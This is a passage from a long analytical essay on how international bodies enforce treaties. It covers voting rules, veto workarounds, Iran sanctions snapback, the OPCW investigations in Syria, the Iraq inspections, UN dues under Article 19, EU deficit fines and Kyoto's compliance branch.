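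Reverse consensus, which the WTO uses to authorise retaliation, protects best against favouritism, but it also lets one government force a response that the other 19 consider a mistake. A rule that lets three quarters of the members stop the response avoids this problem and is still hard for a small group of allies to exploit.

### Taking away the accused state's vote

The United States proposed removing the veto over punishment in June 1946, when Bernard Baruch, its representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a plan for an international authority to control all dangerous atomic work. States that made bombs or separated bomb material without permission would face punishment, and Baruch insisted on "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

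The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto. Most UN members sided with the United States, so Soviet leaders could expect to lose any vote on their own conduct. They also wanted existing bombs destroyed first, while the United States meant to keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Commission endorsed the American approach in December 1946 by 10 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In 1948 the Soviet Union protected its veto by using it to block a Security Council resolution approving the Commission's work.

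Dean Acheson, who had overseen an earlier version of the plan, thought the punishment clause would add little and would ruin any chance of Soviet agreement. If a great power built bombs in violation of the treaty, the others would have to choose between war and accepting the violation, whatever the voting rule.

The UN Charter already contained a weaker version of the idea. Article 27(3) obliges a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on settling it peacefully. The duty does not cover votes on sanctions or military action, so a permanent member could still veto either one against itself. Governments have largely ignored the duty. Lawyers often cite 1960 as the last time a state clearly complied, when Argentina declined to vote on its complaint that Israeli agents had abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from its territory. Council members can avoid the duty by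 calling a matter a "situation" instead of a "dispute", and nobody outside the Council rules on who is a party. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine. Norway said that Russia should have abstained, but the veto stood.

Consensus minus one has had one notable success. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, a forum of Western and formerly communist states, had always required every member's consent to act. In January 1992 its members agreed that they could act without the accused state's consent after "clear, gross and uncorrected" violations of their commitments. That July they suspended Yugoslavia, by then only Serbia and Montenegro, over the war in Bosnia. Russia, the government most sympathetic to Belgrade, agreed to the suspension.

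The members could take only political steps, and only outside the accused state's territory. They still needed Yugoslavia's consent to keep monitors in Kosovo and two other regions, and in 1993 Yugoslavia refused to extend the mission. The organisation, now called the OSCE, has not suspended another member since. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Belarus's vote alone would have been enough to block Russia's suspension.

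The European Union had the same problem with two accused states at once. Under Article 7 of the EU Treaty, four fifths of the member governments can declare a "clear risk" that a country will seriously breach the Union's values. But before the Union can suspend that country's voting rights, all the other governments must agree that a serious and persistent breach exists. The European Commission started the procedure against Poland in 2017, and the European Parliament started it against Hungary in 2018. Each government promised to protect the other, and neither case reached a vote on sanctions. The Commission closed Poland's case in 2024, after Polish voters elected a new government.

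The EU had more success when it stopped requiring unanimity. Under a law in force since 2021, governments can suspend EU payments to a member whose legal failings put the Union's budget at risk. They need a qualified majority, which usually means 55% of the governments, representing 65% of the population. In December 2022 they froze about €6.3 billion intended for Hungary, and Poland alone could not block the decision.

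### Voting to stop an inspection or to start one

Two arms control treaties set opposite defaults for inspecting a suspected violator. A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all members of the Executive Council, or 31 of 41, vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused state may take part in that decision. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 members of its 51-member Executive Council vote for it.

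The accused state's allies would therefore need 31 votes to prevent a chemical inspection, but 22 governments could prevent a nuclear one by abstaining or staying away. The test ban's 30-vote requirement was a compromise. American negotiators had wanted inspections to proceed unless the council stopped them, while China wanted a two-thirds majority to start one. But after the inspectors' first progress report, the inspection continues unless a majority of all council members votes to end it.

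Neither rule has been tested in a real vote. The test ban treaty has not taken effect because several countries that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so. The chemical treaty took effect in 1997, but no member has ever demanded a challenge inspection. As at the WTO, even a response that is hard to block happens only if a member asks for it. A government may hesitate to ask because it would have to reveal intelligence, because the inspectors might find nothing, or because the accused state might demand an inspection in return.

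### How the Security Council turned the veto around

In 2015 the Security Council reversed the default for sanctions on Iran. Iran had agreed with six powers and the EU to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Western powers wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could have vetoed any new resolution. The solution was snapback, meaning the return of suspended sanctions unless a new vote keeps them suspended. Resolution 2231, whose text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), set out the following steps:

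1. A state that belongs to the deal notifies the Council of something it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of the commitments.
2. If no member proposes a resolution to continue the sanctions relief within 10 days, the Council's president must propose one.
3. The Council votes on it within 30 days of the notice.
4. Unless the Council adopts it, six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

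Normally a permanent member can use its veto to prevent sanctions. In Iran's case, the Security Council had to pass a resolution to keep sanctions from returning, so a permanent member that wanted them back could veto it, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* explains. The United States, Britain and France could each do this. Russia and China could also veto the resolution, but that would only have helped to bring the sanctions back.

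Ten years before anyone used the procedure, Russia and China gave up their ability to protect Iran from it in return for limits. The procedure would expire on 18 October 2025, the Council declared that it set no precedent for other states, and restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts that companies had signed while the sanctions were lifted. The state that gave notice could also cancel the process within the 30 days by reporting that the parties had resolved the problem.

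Snapback was automatic only after a government chose to start it. One government could trigger it by stating that it believed Iran had broken the deal, with no finding required. That made snapback fast but easy to dispute, and made its timing a political decision. Iran stopped implementing its nuclear commitments in February 2021. By 2025 its stockpile of enriched uranium was almost 50 times the limit of 202.8 kg, according to IAEA findings in the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025). Yet Britain, France and Germany waited until 28 August 2025 to give notice, about seven weeks before the arrangement expired.

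An earlier attempt had failed because governments disagreed about who could start the process. The United States left the deal in 2018 but tried to trigger snapback in August 2020. It argued in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020) that the resolution still gave it a "fixed right" to do this, regardless of its actions on the deal. Nearly every other Council member rejected this argument. The Council never voted on a resolution to continue the relief, and other governments carried on as if the relief still applied. The drafters had made the response automatic but had not named anyone to decide whether a notice was valid.

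### The votes of September 2025

Britain, France and Germany did belong to the deal, so their notice was harder to dismiss. Security Council Report (2025), a research organisation that follows the Council, recorded that South Korea, as Council president, proposed the required resolution on 8 September. Britain said the three governments had offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, dealt with concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious negotiations. They were using the 30 days to bargain. An ordinary threat of sanctions would have given them little leverage, because Iran could have relied on a Russian or Chinese veto.

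On 19 September only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue the relief. Nine members voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even without the three Western vetoes. But reversing the default still decided the outcome, because if the same nine governments had had to propose new sanctions, they would have had just enough votes, and Russia or China could have vetoed the proposal.

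A week later Russia and China proposed extending the whole arrangement by six months and lost by the same count. The Russian representative said "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned on 27 September at 8 p.m. New York time. They include an asset freeze, an arms embargo and penalties on Iran's development of ballistic missiles.

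Russia, China and Iran call the notice null and void. In an August 2025 letter circulated by the United Nations (2025), Russia argued that the American withdrawal and the Europeans' failure to keep their own commitments had together breached the resolution. It also argued that the Europeans had not gone through the deal's dispute-settlement procedure, which the Europeans said they had activated in January 2020. If the notice was invalid, the resolution expired on 18 October 2025 and the remaining restrictions ended with it.

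The Europeans have the stronger case on the wording of the resolution. A participant need only give notice that it believes another has failed to meet its commitments, and the text only "encourages" participants to use the deal's own procedures first. The resolution also cancels the October expiry if the old sanctions have already returned. Russia's complaint about fairness is stronger, since the United States left the deal first and Iran lost much of the trade it had been promised, but the drafters did not make snapback conditional on the accuser's good behaviour.

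### Sanctions with nobody to monitor them

By late 2026 governments were enforcing the sanctions very unevenly. Britain maintained that the sanctions bound every UN member, but Russia and China did not consider themselves bound. VOA reported that the United States accused Russia of supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026 in breach of one of the restored resolutions.

The UN's system for overseeing the sanctions has barely worked since they returned. Snapback formally restored a committee of all 15 Council members and a panel of independent experts to investigate violations. But the Council appoints the experts by consensus, according to Nichols (2026) in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*. Its members never approved the candidates the Secretary-General proposed. In April 2026 Russia and China also opposed an American request to update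 the sanctions list, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

The committee also lacked a chair. Council members appoint the chairs of all their committees as one package, so the quarrel over Iran held up the appointments for every other committee. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) calls the delay the longest on record. Colombia proposed separating the Iran committee from the rest. Most members accepted its plan, including the Western powers, which had opposed separation, but Russia and China objected because the plan involved convening the committee. By August the dispute had lasted eight months, and an analyst cited in Massoud's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026) said that Russia was retaliating for the return of the sanctions.

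The other members could get around some of these obstacles. Each month's Council president took over urgent committee work, although China declined to circulate the Iran committee's report when it was president in May. In March Russia and China tried to prevent a briefing on the committee's work, but the Council voted 11 to 2 to hold the meeting. Permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions such as this one.

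Russia and China could, however, veto the renewal of the expert panel's mandate, which was due to expire on 26 September 2026. They did so on 17 September, although 11 Council members voted for renewal, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The sanctions committee survived because, unlike the panel, it has no fixed term, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*.

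The drafters had reversed the default for the sanctions but left the ordinary rules in place for appointing experts, choosing a chair and renewing the panel. In September 2025, before the sanctions returned, Security Council Report noted that Russia and China might obstruct the committee and the panel even if the sanctions were legally binding. The drafters could have let the Secretary-General appoint the experts if the Council failed to agree, much as the WTO's Director-General can appoint panelists. They could also have let the panel continue until the Council voted to abolish it, so that any of the three Western powers could have vetoed its abolition. Security Council Report suggests allocating the chairs by alphabetical order, regional rotation or lot.

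Governments that want the sanctions enforced can still monitor them outside the Council. After a Russian veto ended the expert panel on North Korea in 2024, the United States and its allies set up their own monitoring team. By 1 October 2026 the United States was seeking a similar body for Iran (Massoud 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). Russia and China can't veto such a body, but they can dismiss its reports as the work of Iran's opponents, which would have been harder with experts they had helped appoint.

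## Can a technical body make the finding without political pressure?

Russia and China lost the vote on the Iran sanctions, then ended the mandate of the experts who were supposed to monitor the sanctions. Experts would probably face heavier pressure under an automatic treaty, because their finding would trigger the penalty. Governments could no longer protect an ally by voting against the penalty, so they would have to prevent the finding.

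In the invented solvent treaty, suppose Korrin expects the political council to ban its $20 billion of chemical exports in one case out of ten. A finding then costs it $2 billion a year on average. If an automatic ban would stop half of those exports, a finding costs it $10 billion a year. Korrin then has five times as much to gain by bribing an inspector, cutting the laboratory's budget or discrediting its results. Korrin's competitors could also apply pressure, since they would gain more from a false finding.

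### Six ways to protect a technical body

| Protection | How it works | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and tenure | A neutral official, or a vote that no single state can block, fills each post for a long fixed term | A government keeps posts empty, as the United States did at the WTO's Appellate Body, or experts soften a report to keep their jobs |
| Assured funding | Members owe fixed contributions, and the old budget continues if they can't agree on a new one | The accused state or a large donor threatens to withhold money |
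| Its own data | The body takes samples, runs monitoring stations and buys satellite images | The body has to trust figures from the accused state, which would have missed the CFC-11 emissions |
| A published standard of proof | The body announces before any case how strong the evidence must be | Experts demand more proof against a powerful state than against a weak one |
| A duty to report | Officials must pass on any doubt that they cannot resolve | Officials keep quiet to avoid a quarrel |
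| Separation of fact from legal judgement | Inspectors establish what happened, and others decide whether it broke the treaty | Inspectors choose their words to bring about a penalty or avoid one |

Staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, must tell its Executive Council about any doubt over compliance that they can't resolve with the state concerned. Reporting a doubt is easier than making an accusation. Goldschmidt expected nuclear inspectors to report serious breaches even without such a duty, for fear of later exposure, but a written duty also gives officials a reason to refuse a government that asks them to keep quiet.

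Separating fact from law is harder under an automatic treaty. Findlay wants the IAEA's staff to supply accurate evidence and its Board to take responsibility for declaring non-compliance. If a penalty follows automatically, no board takes that responsibility. The lack of a board matters little for a limit measured in tonnes, but for a vaguer obligation the drafters would need a separate panel of lawyers with the same protections as the inspectors.

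### How the investigators in Syria lost their mandate

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, during its civil war, and declared a stockpile for destruction. Gas attacks continued. An OPCW fact-finding mission could establish that somebody had used a chemical weapon, but it had no authority to say who. In 2015 the Security Council, including Russia, unanimously created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible.

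By late 2016 the joint investigators had blamed Syrian government forces for three attacks and the Islamic State group for one. Russia and China vetoed sanctions based on these findings in February 2017. Five weeks later sarin, a nerve agent, killed about 100 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun.

The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017) describes the investigation of that attack. The investigators examined eight possible explanations and interviewed 17 witnesses whom the fact-finding mission had not interviewed. Outside experts concluded that a heavy object falling at high speed, probably an aerial bomb, had made the crater from which the sarin spread. A laboratory study found that the sarin had most likely been made with a chemical from Syria's original stockpile. A Syrian aircraft had been in the immediate vicinity. The three leaders of the investigation said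 they were "confident" that Syria was responsible. In the same report, they blamed Islamic State for an attack with mustard gas at Umm Hawsh.

Russia vetoed a one-year extension of the mandate on 24 October 2017, two days before the investigators delivered this report. The vote was 11 to 2 with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. Russia's ambassador said the Council should read the report first. Uruguay's ambassador warned of another interruption like the one in 2016, when a late renewal stopped the work for six months and many experienced staff left. A government can therefore damage an investigation just by leaving its staff unsure whether they will keep their jobs.

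After the report came out, Russia objected to its methods, according to the United Nations' *Government, ‘Islamic State’ Known to Have Used Gas in Syria* (2017). Russia said the investigators had worked remotely, had not kept a full record of who handled the evidence, and had not looked for traces of sarin at the air base they visited. It also argued that anyone could have made the sarin to incriminate Syria.

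Some of this criticism was fair. The investigators never went to Khan Shaykhun, because an armed group on the UN's terrorism list controlled it and somebody had filled the crater with concrete. Ethiopia questioned how the investigators could be so confident, and Kazakhstan was not convinced by the conclusion about the aircraft. Both governments still wanted the investigation to continue.

On 16 November Russia vetoed a second American proposal, which again got 11 votes in favour and 2 against, with 2 abstentions. Russia's own draft, which Bolivia put to the vote, got 4 in favour and 7 against. It would have sent investigators to the town and back to the air base. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Resolutions on Investigative Mechanism in Syria* (2017) reports that it would also have welcomed Syria's "full and profound cooperation". UN News' *Security Council fails at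 fresh attempt to renew panel* (2017) reports that Japan proposed a 30-day extension the next day to allow more talks, and Russia vetoed that too. The mandate expired that day. If Russia mainly wanted better methods, it had little reason to refuse another month to negotiate them.

### Moving the investigation out of reach of the veto

No state has a veto at the OPCW, because its members can decide by two thirds of the votes cast when they can't reach consensus. In June 2018 Britain proposed that the OPCW's own staff should identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria. Members rejected five amendments from Belarus, Burundi, Iran, Kazakhstan and Venezuela, then adopted the proposal by 82 votes to 24, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018). SIPRI, a peace research institute, counts 26 abstentions. The opponents included India, South Africa and the Philippines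 as well as Russia, China and Syria.

In *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*, Kalamanov (2018) set out Russia's legal objection that states had not accepted a power to attribute chemical attacks when they signed the Convention, so only an amendment could create it. Russia also argued that attribution was part of the Security Council's exclusive right to take coercive measures. The majority answered, in the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), that the members may take decisions on any matter within the scope of the Convention.

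Russia's argument about coercion is weak in this case, because naming an attacker does not force anyone to do anything. It would be stronger under an automatic treaty, where the finding would trigger a penalty. Drafters can avoid the dispute by writing the power to identify violators into the original treaty.

Russia and China tried to curb the OPCW's new power in November 2018 and lost by 82 votes to 30, The Moscow Times reported. Russia and its allies also challenged the organization's budget, which members usually approve by consensus. The budget passed on a vote, but if one state could have blocked it, Russia would have had another way to stop the investigation.

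The OPCW's new Investigation and Identification Team published its first report in April 2020. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syria's air force had dropped sarin twice and chlorine once on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. That July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved, disclose any other chemical weapons and correct its original declaration, but Syria did none of these things. The Council's decision passed by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

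In April 2021, four years after the attacks, the full membership suspended Syria's right to vote, to stand for election to the Executive Council and to hold office. The Oman Observer reports a vote of 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions. It was the first suspension in the OPCW's history (Quinn and Masterson, 2021, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*). The Russian Federation (2021) called it "a black day". L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) describes the penalty as largely symbolic.

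### How Syria got its votes back

The 2021 decision tied the end of Syria's suspension to a technical judgement: a report by the OPCW's Director-General that Syria had completed all the measures demanded in 2020. Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government opened sites and records to the inspectors. In November 2025 the members let the Executive Council restore Syria's rights on the basis of "any progress made", and added that this set no precedent, according to the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025).

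The Council restored the rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal that 67 states sponsored. *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (Abdulghany, 2026) points out that 19 of the 26 issues the OPCW's staff had raised were still unresolved ten days before the decision. Syria must still declare and destroy its weapons, and those who ordered the attacks remain criminally responsible. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, commended Syria's cooperation in November. Two days later, Syria's state news agency announced the destruction of a first chemical missile under OPCW verification (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*).

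The members replaced a technical condition with a political decision once the condition became inconvenient. They had a good reason, since the original rule would have kept punishing a cooperative government for what its predecessor had hidden. But governments could use the same method to protect an ally that had not reformed.

### Inspectors in Iraq

In Iraq the pressure came mostly from the accuser, rather than from an ally of the accused state as in Syria. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council set up the UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors and went on paying them. UNSCOM also relied on American spy planes and on intelligence from several countries, because Iraq was hiding much of what it had.

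UNSCOM began listening in on Iraqi communications to find out how Iraq was hiding weapons. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence agencies had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's military for their own purposes, partly without the knowledge of UNSCOM's leaders. The reports gave Iraq evidence for its long-standing claim that the inspectors were spies. Iraq also had other reasons to want them gone, since it had denied until 1995 that it had ever made biological weapons. The inspectors had left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and UN weapons inspections did not resume for almost four years.

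The Council replaced UNSCOM with a more independent body, UNMOVIC. The UN employed its inspectors and paid them out of Iraq's oil revenue, so their home governments could not stop their wages. Its head, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, accepted information from intelligence agencies but would not give them any in return.

When inspections restarted in November 2002, the US government was already saying that Iraq certainly had banned weapons. Blix told the Security Council on 14 February 2003 that his teams had found none, apart from a small number of empty chemical munitions. Iraq could not account for many weapons it had once held, but Blix warned against concluding that they still existed. He also questioned a satellite image that Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, had presented as evidence that Iraq had cleared a site before an inspection. On 7 March ElBaradei, whose agency handled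 the nuclear inspections, said there was no sign of a revived nuclear programme and that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger were not authentic.

The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March. An American-led search later found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Blix has said he too had suspected Iraq of hiding some, so the inspectors' reports were more accurate than their leader's suspicion. The inspectors' refusal to confirm the American claims did not prevent the war, but it probably made the Council's approval harder to get. The United States and Britain withdrew a resolution that lacked enough support.

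In November 2017 Russia's ambassador compared the case against Syria with those American claims about Iraq. But UN investigators made the accusation against Syria, whereas the claims about Iraq came from a government, and UN inspectors had declined to support them.

### Judgement, intelligence and power

Experts who are free from political control still have to make judgements. Syria's ambassador counted 32 uses of "likely" and "unlikely" in the report on Khan Shaykhun. The investigators could not completely rule out that a device on the ground had made the crater, or establish which air base the aircraft had come from. They had to decide whether the rest of the evidence was strong enough to support a finding. If investigators had to be certain, they could hardly ever make a finding about an attack in a war zone.

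Publishing the standard of proof lets outsiders check that judgement, and it forces drafters to decide how much proof each penalty requires. The joint investigators required credible and reliable evidence, with independent confirmation of every significant element. The later OPCW team needed "reasonable grounds". That standard may be enough to take away a state's vote, but governments may want stronger proof before a trade ban starts automatically.

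Investigators also depend on states for information. The joint investigators could not compel anyone to hand over documents, and 12 governments supplied material on the two attacks. The investigators looked for at least one other independent source each time, and watched for circular reporting, in which several sources repeat a single original claim. These precautions make it harder to plant false evidence, but they don't help when a government shares information about its enemies but not its friends.

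The third objection is that experts can name a violator but can't punish it. In 2017, for example, Russia and China vetoed sanctions on Syria. An automatic response is meant to solve this problem, but it would also give governments more reason to fight over the experts' appointments, budgets and mandates.

### Does independence change the outcome?

The chemical attacks on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in Syria took place within two weeks of each other, and investigators blamed the Syrian government for both. The Security Council's investigators, who examined Khan Shaykhun, lost their mandate three weeks after delivering their report. The OPCW's team, which examined Ltamenah, kept its mandate, and its report led to the suspension of a few of Syria's voting rights a year later. Russia opposed both investigations but had a veto over only the first, so the power to end a mandate probably explains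 much of the difference. The penalties also differed, and governments may have found it easier to suspend voting rights than it would have been to impose sanctions.

There is little sign that the findings changed the Assad government's behavior. Its forces used sarin in 2017 after investigators had named them for earlier attacks, and it never met the demands of 2020. Syria began cooperating only after that government fell. Inspectors have since found hidden munitions, and in June 2026 the new government added facilities, materials and weapons to its predecessor's declaration, confirming doubts that OPCW staff had held for years.

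In both Iraq and Syria, then, later searches supported inspectors whom powerful governments had contradicted. That is some evidence that independence makes findings more accurate, but it comes from cases where the inspectors resisted pressure. If experts elsewhere gave in to pressure and left a violation out of their report, outsiders may never have heard about it.

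## What happens when an automatic penalty is due from a powerful state?

Governments have less room to dispute a finding when anyone can check the facts, as with an unpaid bill or a published budget deficit. The UN Charter, the European Union's budget rules and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change all attach penalties to such figures. Under all three, a penalty eventually came due from a state the other members did not want to confront.

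### The session without votes

Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member that falls two years behind on its dues loses its vote in the General Assembly. The Soviet Union and France were the first great powers to fall that far behind. The Soviet Union refused to pay for the UN forces in Egypt and the Congo, and France refused to pay for the Congo force, because they denied that the Assembly could charge members for these operations. In 1962 the International Court of Justice advised, by nine votes to five, that the costs were ordinary UN expenses, and the Assembly accepted its opinion.

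By the time the Assembly met in December 1964, the Soviet debt had passed the limit, and France's passed it a month later. The United States said that the Soviet Union had lost its vote automatically. The Soviet Union replied that only a two-thirds majority of the Assembly could take its vote away, and hinted that it might leave the UN. Most other members wanted neither a Soviet walkout nor an open breach of the Charter, so they agreed not to vote on anything, which meant that nobody had to rule on who was entitled to vote. The president declared measures adopted when nobody objected, and members filled seats on the Security Council through private consultations.

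Albania broke the truce in February 1965 by demanding a vote. The Assembly voted 97 to 2 to support its president and carried on as before. In August the US ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, accepted that the Assembly would not apply Article 19 to these debts, but said that the United States would claim the same right to withhold money when it had compelling reasons.

Smaller states have had no such help. Iran lost its vote in January 2022, when US sanctions made it hard to transfer money to the UN, and got it back after South Korea paid about $18 million from frozen Iranian funds. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Venezuela had no vote in January 2026 because it owed $38 million. The United States owed nearly $2.2 billion to the regular budget at the time and could still vote.

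That contrast is not as bad as it looks, because Article 19 measures a debt against the member's own yearly bill. ISHR puts Venezuela's debt at nearly 16 years of contributions. By the same measure, a poor country can lose its vote over a small sum. A debt of $80,000 is enough for the smallest contributors, which are billed less than $40,000 a year, according to congressional testimony by Schaefer (2026).

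### How close the United States came in 2026

The United States had been near the limit before. Eurasia Review's *United Nations Issues* recounts that American policymakers worried in the 1990s that the country would lose its vote. In 1999 Congress and the administration agreed on conditions for paying some of the debt, including a smaller American share of the UN's costs. The other members agreed in 2000 to cut the US share of the regular budget from 25% to 22%, and the United States kept its vote.

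The United States paid nothing in 2025 and made a single payment of $160 million in February 2026, according to ABC News' *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026). Schaefer puts the American bills for 2026 at about $2.2 billion, including peacekeeping. If the bills for 2025 were similar, a debt of roughly $4.4 billion would be enough for the United States to lose its vote in January 2027. By August 2026 it owed about $5 billion by the UN's count, although Washington has said the real figure is much lower.

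In September the United States paid $725 million towards the UN's regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping. A UN spokesman then said the country no longer risked losing its vote in 2027, the Thai news site RYT9 reported in *สหรัฐยอมจ่าย 725 ล้านดอลล์ให้ UN หวังรักษาสิทธิออกเสียงใน UNGA* (2026). At the end of the month the United States still owed $1.31 billion to the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026). The total, $4.26 billion, was just below the rough limit. Without the September payments it would have been about $5.1 billion, well above the limit.

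The size of the payments suggests that someone in the US government was keeping track of the limit. The former UN official Eugene Chen estimated in 2025 that the United States would need to pay around $1 billion to keep its vote, in *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?* on the newsletter casquebleu. The payments of February and September 2026 add up to $987 million. But the administration gave no reason when Reuters asked about its plans, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*. The money also came when the UN was struggling to pay salaries and shortly before President Trump was due to address the Assembly.

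If Article 19 did prompt the payment, the rule had a limited effect. It only requires a member to keep its debt below two years' bills. Chen notes that a country close to the limit has to pay about a full year's bill every year to stay under it, so the debt stops growing but never has to shrink. Losing the vote also would not have affected the American veto in the Security Council. Chen still expected the United States to exceed the limit by 2028.

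### France and Germany stop the clock

Germany wanted strict budget rules for the euro more than any other country did. In 1995 its finance minister, Theo Waigel, proposed fines that would start automatically when a government borrowed too much. Other governments insisted that ministers should vote on each case. The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 allowed fines of up to 0.5% of GDP for deficits above 3% of GDP. Before imposing a fine, ministers had to find the deficit excessive, recommend cuts, decide that the government had not made them and give it formal notice. Each step, including the fine itself, needed a qualified majority, with more votes for larger countries.

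Portugal was the first country to enter this procedure, in 2002, and it cut spending during a downturn to bring its deficit back under 3%. Germany and France followed in 2003. That November the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed giving both countries formal notice, the last step before sanctions. The ministers' vote fell short of the required majority, and they instead adopted a text of their own that put both procedures on hold. Neither country could vote on its own case at this stage, but each could vote on the other's, and other governments with large deficits could expect to need the same leniency.

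The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the European Court of Justice ruled that ministers could decline to adopt the Commission's proposals but could not replace the treaty's procedure with one of their own. France and Germany were therefore safe from penalties as long as the ministers failed to agree. In 2005 the governments rewrote the Pact to allow longer deadlines and more mitigating circumstances.

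### A fine of zero

After the debt crisis of 2010, the EU tried to take this decision away from the ministers. A law in force since December 2011 reverses the default, as snapback does, so that a fine on a euro country takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. The normal fine is 0.2% of the country's GDP.

Spain and Portugal were the first to reach this stage. In 2015 Spain's deficit was 5.1% of GDP, against a target of 4.2%, and Portugal's was 4.4% when it should have been below 3%. On 12 July 2016 the ministers found that neither government had taken effective action. The normal fine would have been about €2.2 billion for Spain and €360 million for Portugal. But the law allowed the Commission to reduce or cancel a fine if a government gave good reasons, and two weeks later it proposed fines of zero. The ministers let the proposal through in August.

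The Commission had defensible reasons for this decision. Both countries had been through a deep recession and harsh spending cuts, and a fine would have made their deficits larger. But the voting rule, which was meant to stop ministers from blocking a fine, now made it harder for them to insist on one, because they would have needed a qualified majority to overturn the fine of zero. The 2011 law had kept discretion in the process but moved it to the Commission. Commissioners also had political allies to consider. That May, the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, said it had been lenient with France's deficit "because it is France".

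By the time the EU reformed its rules in 2024, no government had paid a fine for its deficit, though the EU had fined governments over their budget statistics. Spain had to pay about €19 million in 2015 and Austria about €27 million in 2018, after regional authorities in Valencia and Salzburg had misreported their finances. These fines were small, and investigators had to show only that officials had supplied false figures, deliberately or through serious negligence, so nobody had to decide how much austerity an economy could stand.

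### Did large countries get milder treatment?

In a 2016 study, the political scientists Nicole Baerg and Mark Hallerberg looked for favouritism by comparing the Commission's draft assessments of national budgets with the versions that ministers adopted. Ministers weakened the text more often for powerful states and for states whose citizens were hostile to the EU. The drafts provide a benchmark for how each country would have fared without the ministers, which a comparison of a few famous cases would lack. However, this method can't detect leniency already in the drafts, and Juncker's remark suggests that there was some.

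Large countries may also break the rules more often for reasons unrelated to having allies on the council. Marco Buti and Lucio Pench, economists at the Commission, argued in 2004 that large countries had weaker incentives to comply than small ones. Portugal and Spain both received fines of zero, so size alone doesn't explain which countries avoided a penalty. The Commission may have found it hard to fine any country.

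The 2024 reform responds to that difficulty by making the fines smaller. The 3% limit remains, but each government now agrees on a spending path for four to seven years. A euro country that ignores a formal notice can be fined up to 0.05% of its GDP every six months until it acts. For France, each fine would be up to about €1.5 billion. Ministers may be more willing to impose a fine of that size, but a government facing protests over its budget may also be more willing to pay it.

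In July 2024 ministers started deficit procedures under the new rules against seven countries, including the two largest, France and Italy. The decision will be harder if either of those two misses its path and the Commission has to propose a fine.

### Kyoto's enforcement branch

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which capped industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions from 2008 to 2012, had unusually strict enforcement for an environmental treaty. Its enforcement branch may be the only body of this kind whose decisions were formally binding, according to *The New Generation of Environmental Non-Compliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy* (2024).

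The branch had ten members who served as individuals. A case usually began when expert reviewers found a problem in a country's report that the country did not fix. If the branch confirmed the problem, the rules set the consequence:

- A country whose emissions accounts fell short of the required standard lost its right to trade emission allowances until it had corrected them.
- A country that exceeded its cap had to draw up a plan for complying, could no longer sell allowances, and lost 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every tonne of excess.

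An accused state could appeal to the other parties only by arguing that the branch had denied it a fair hearing, and it needed three quarters of their votes to win.

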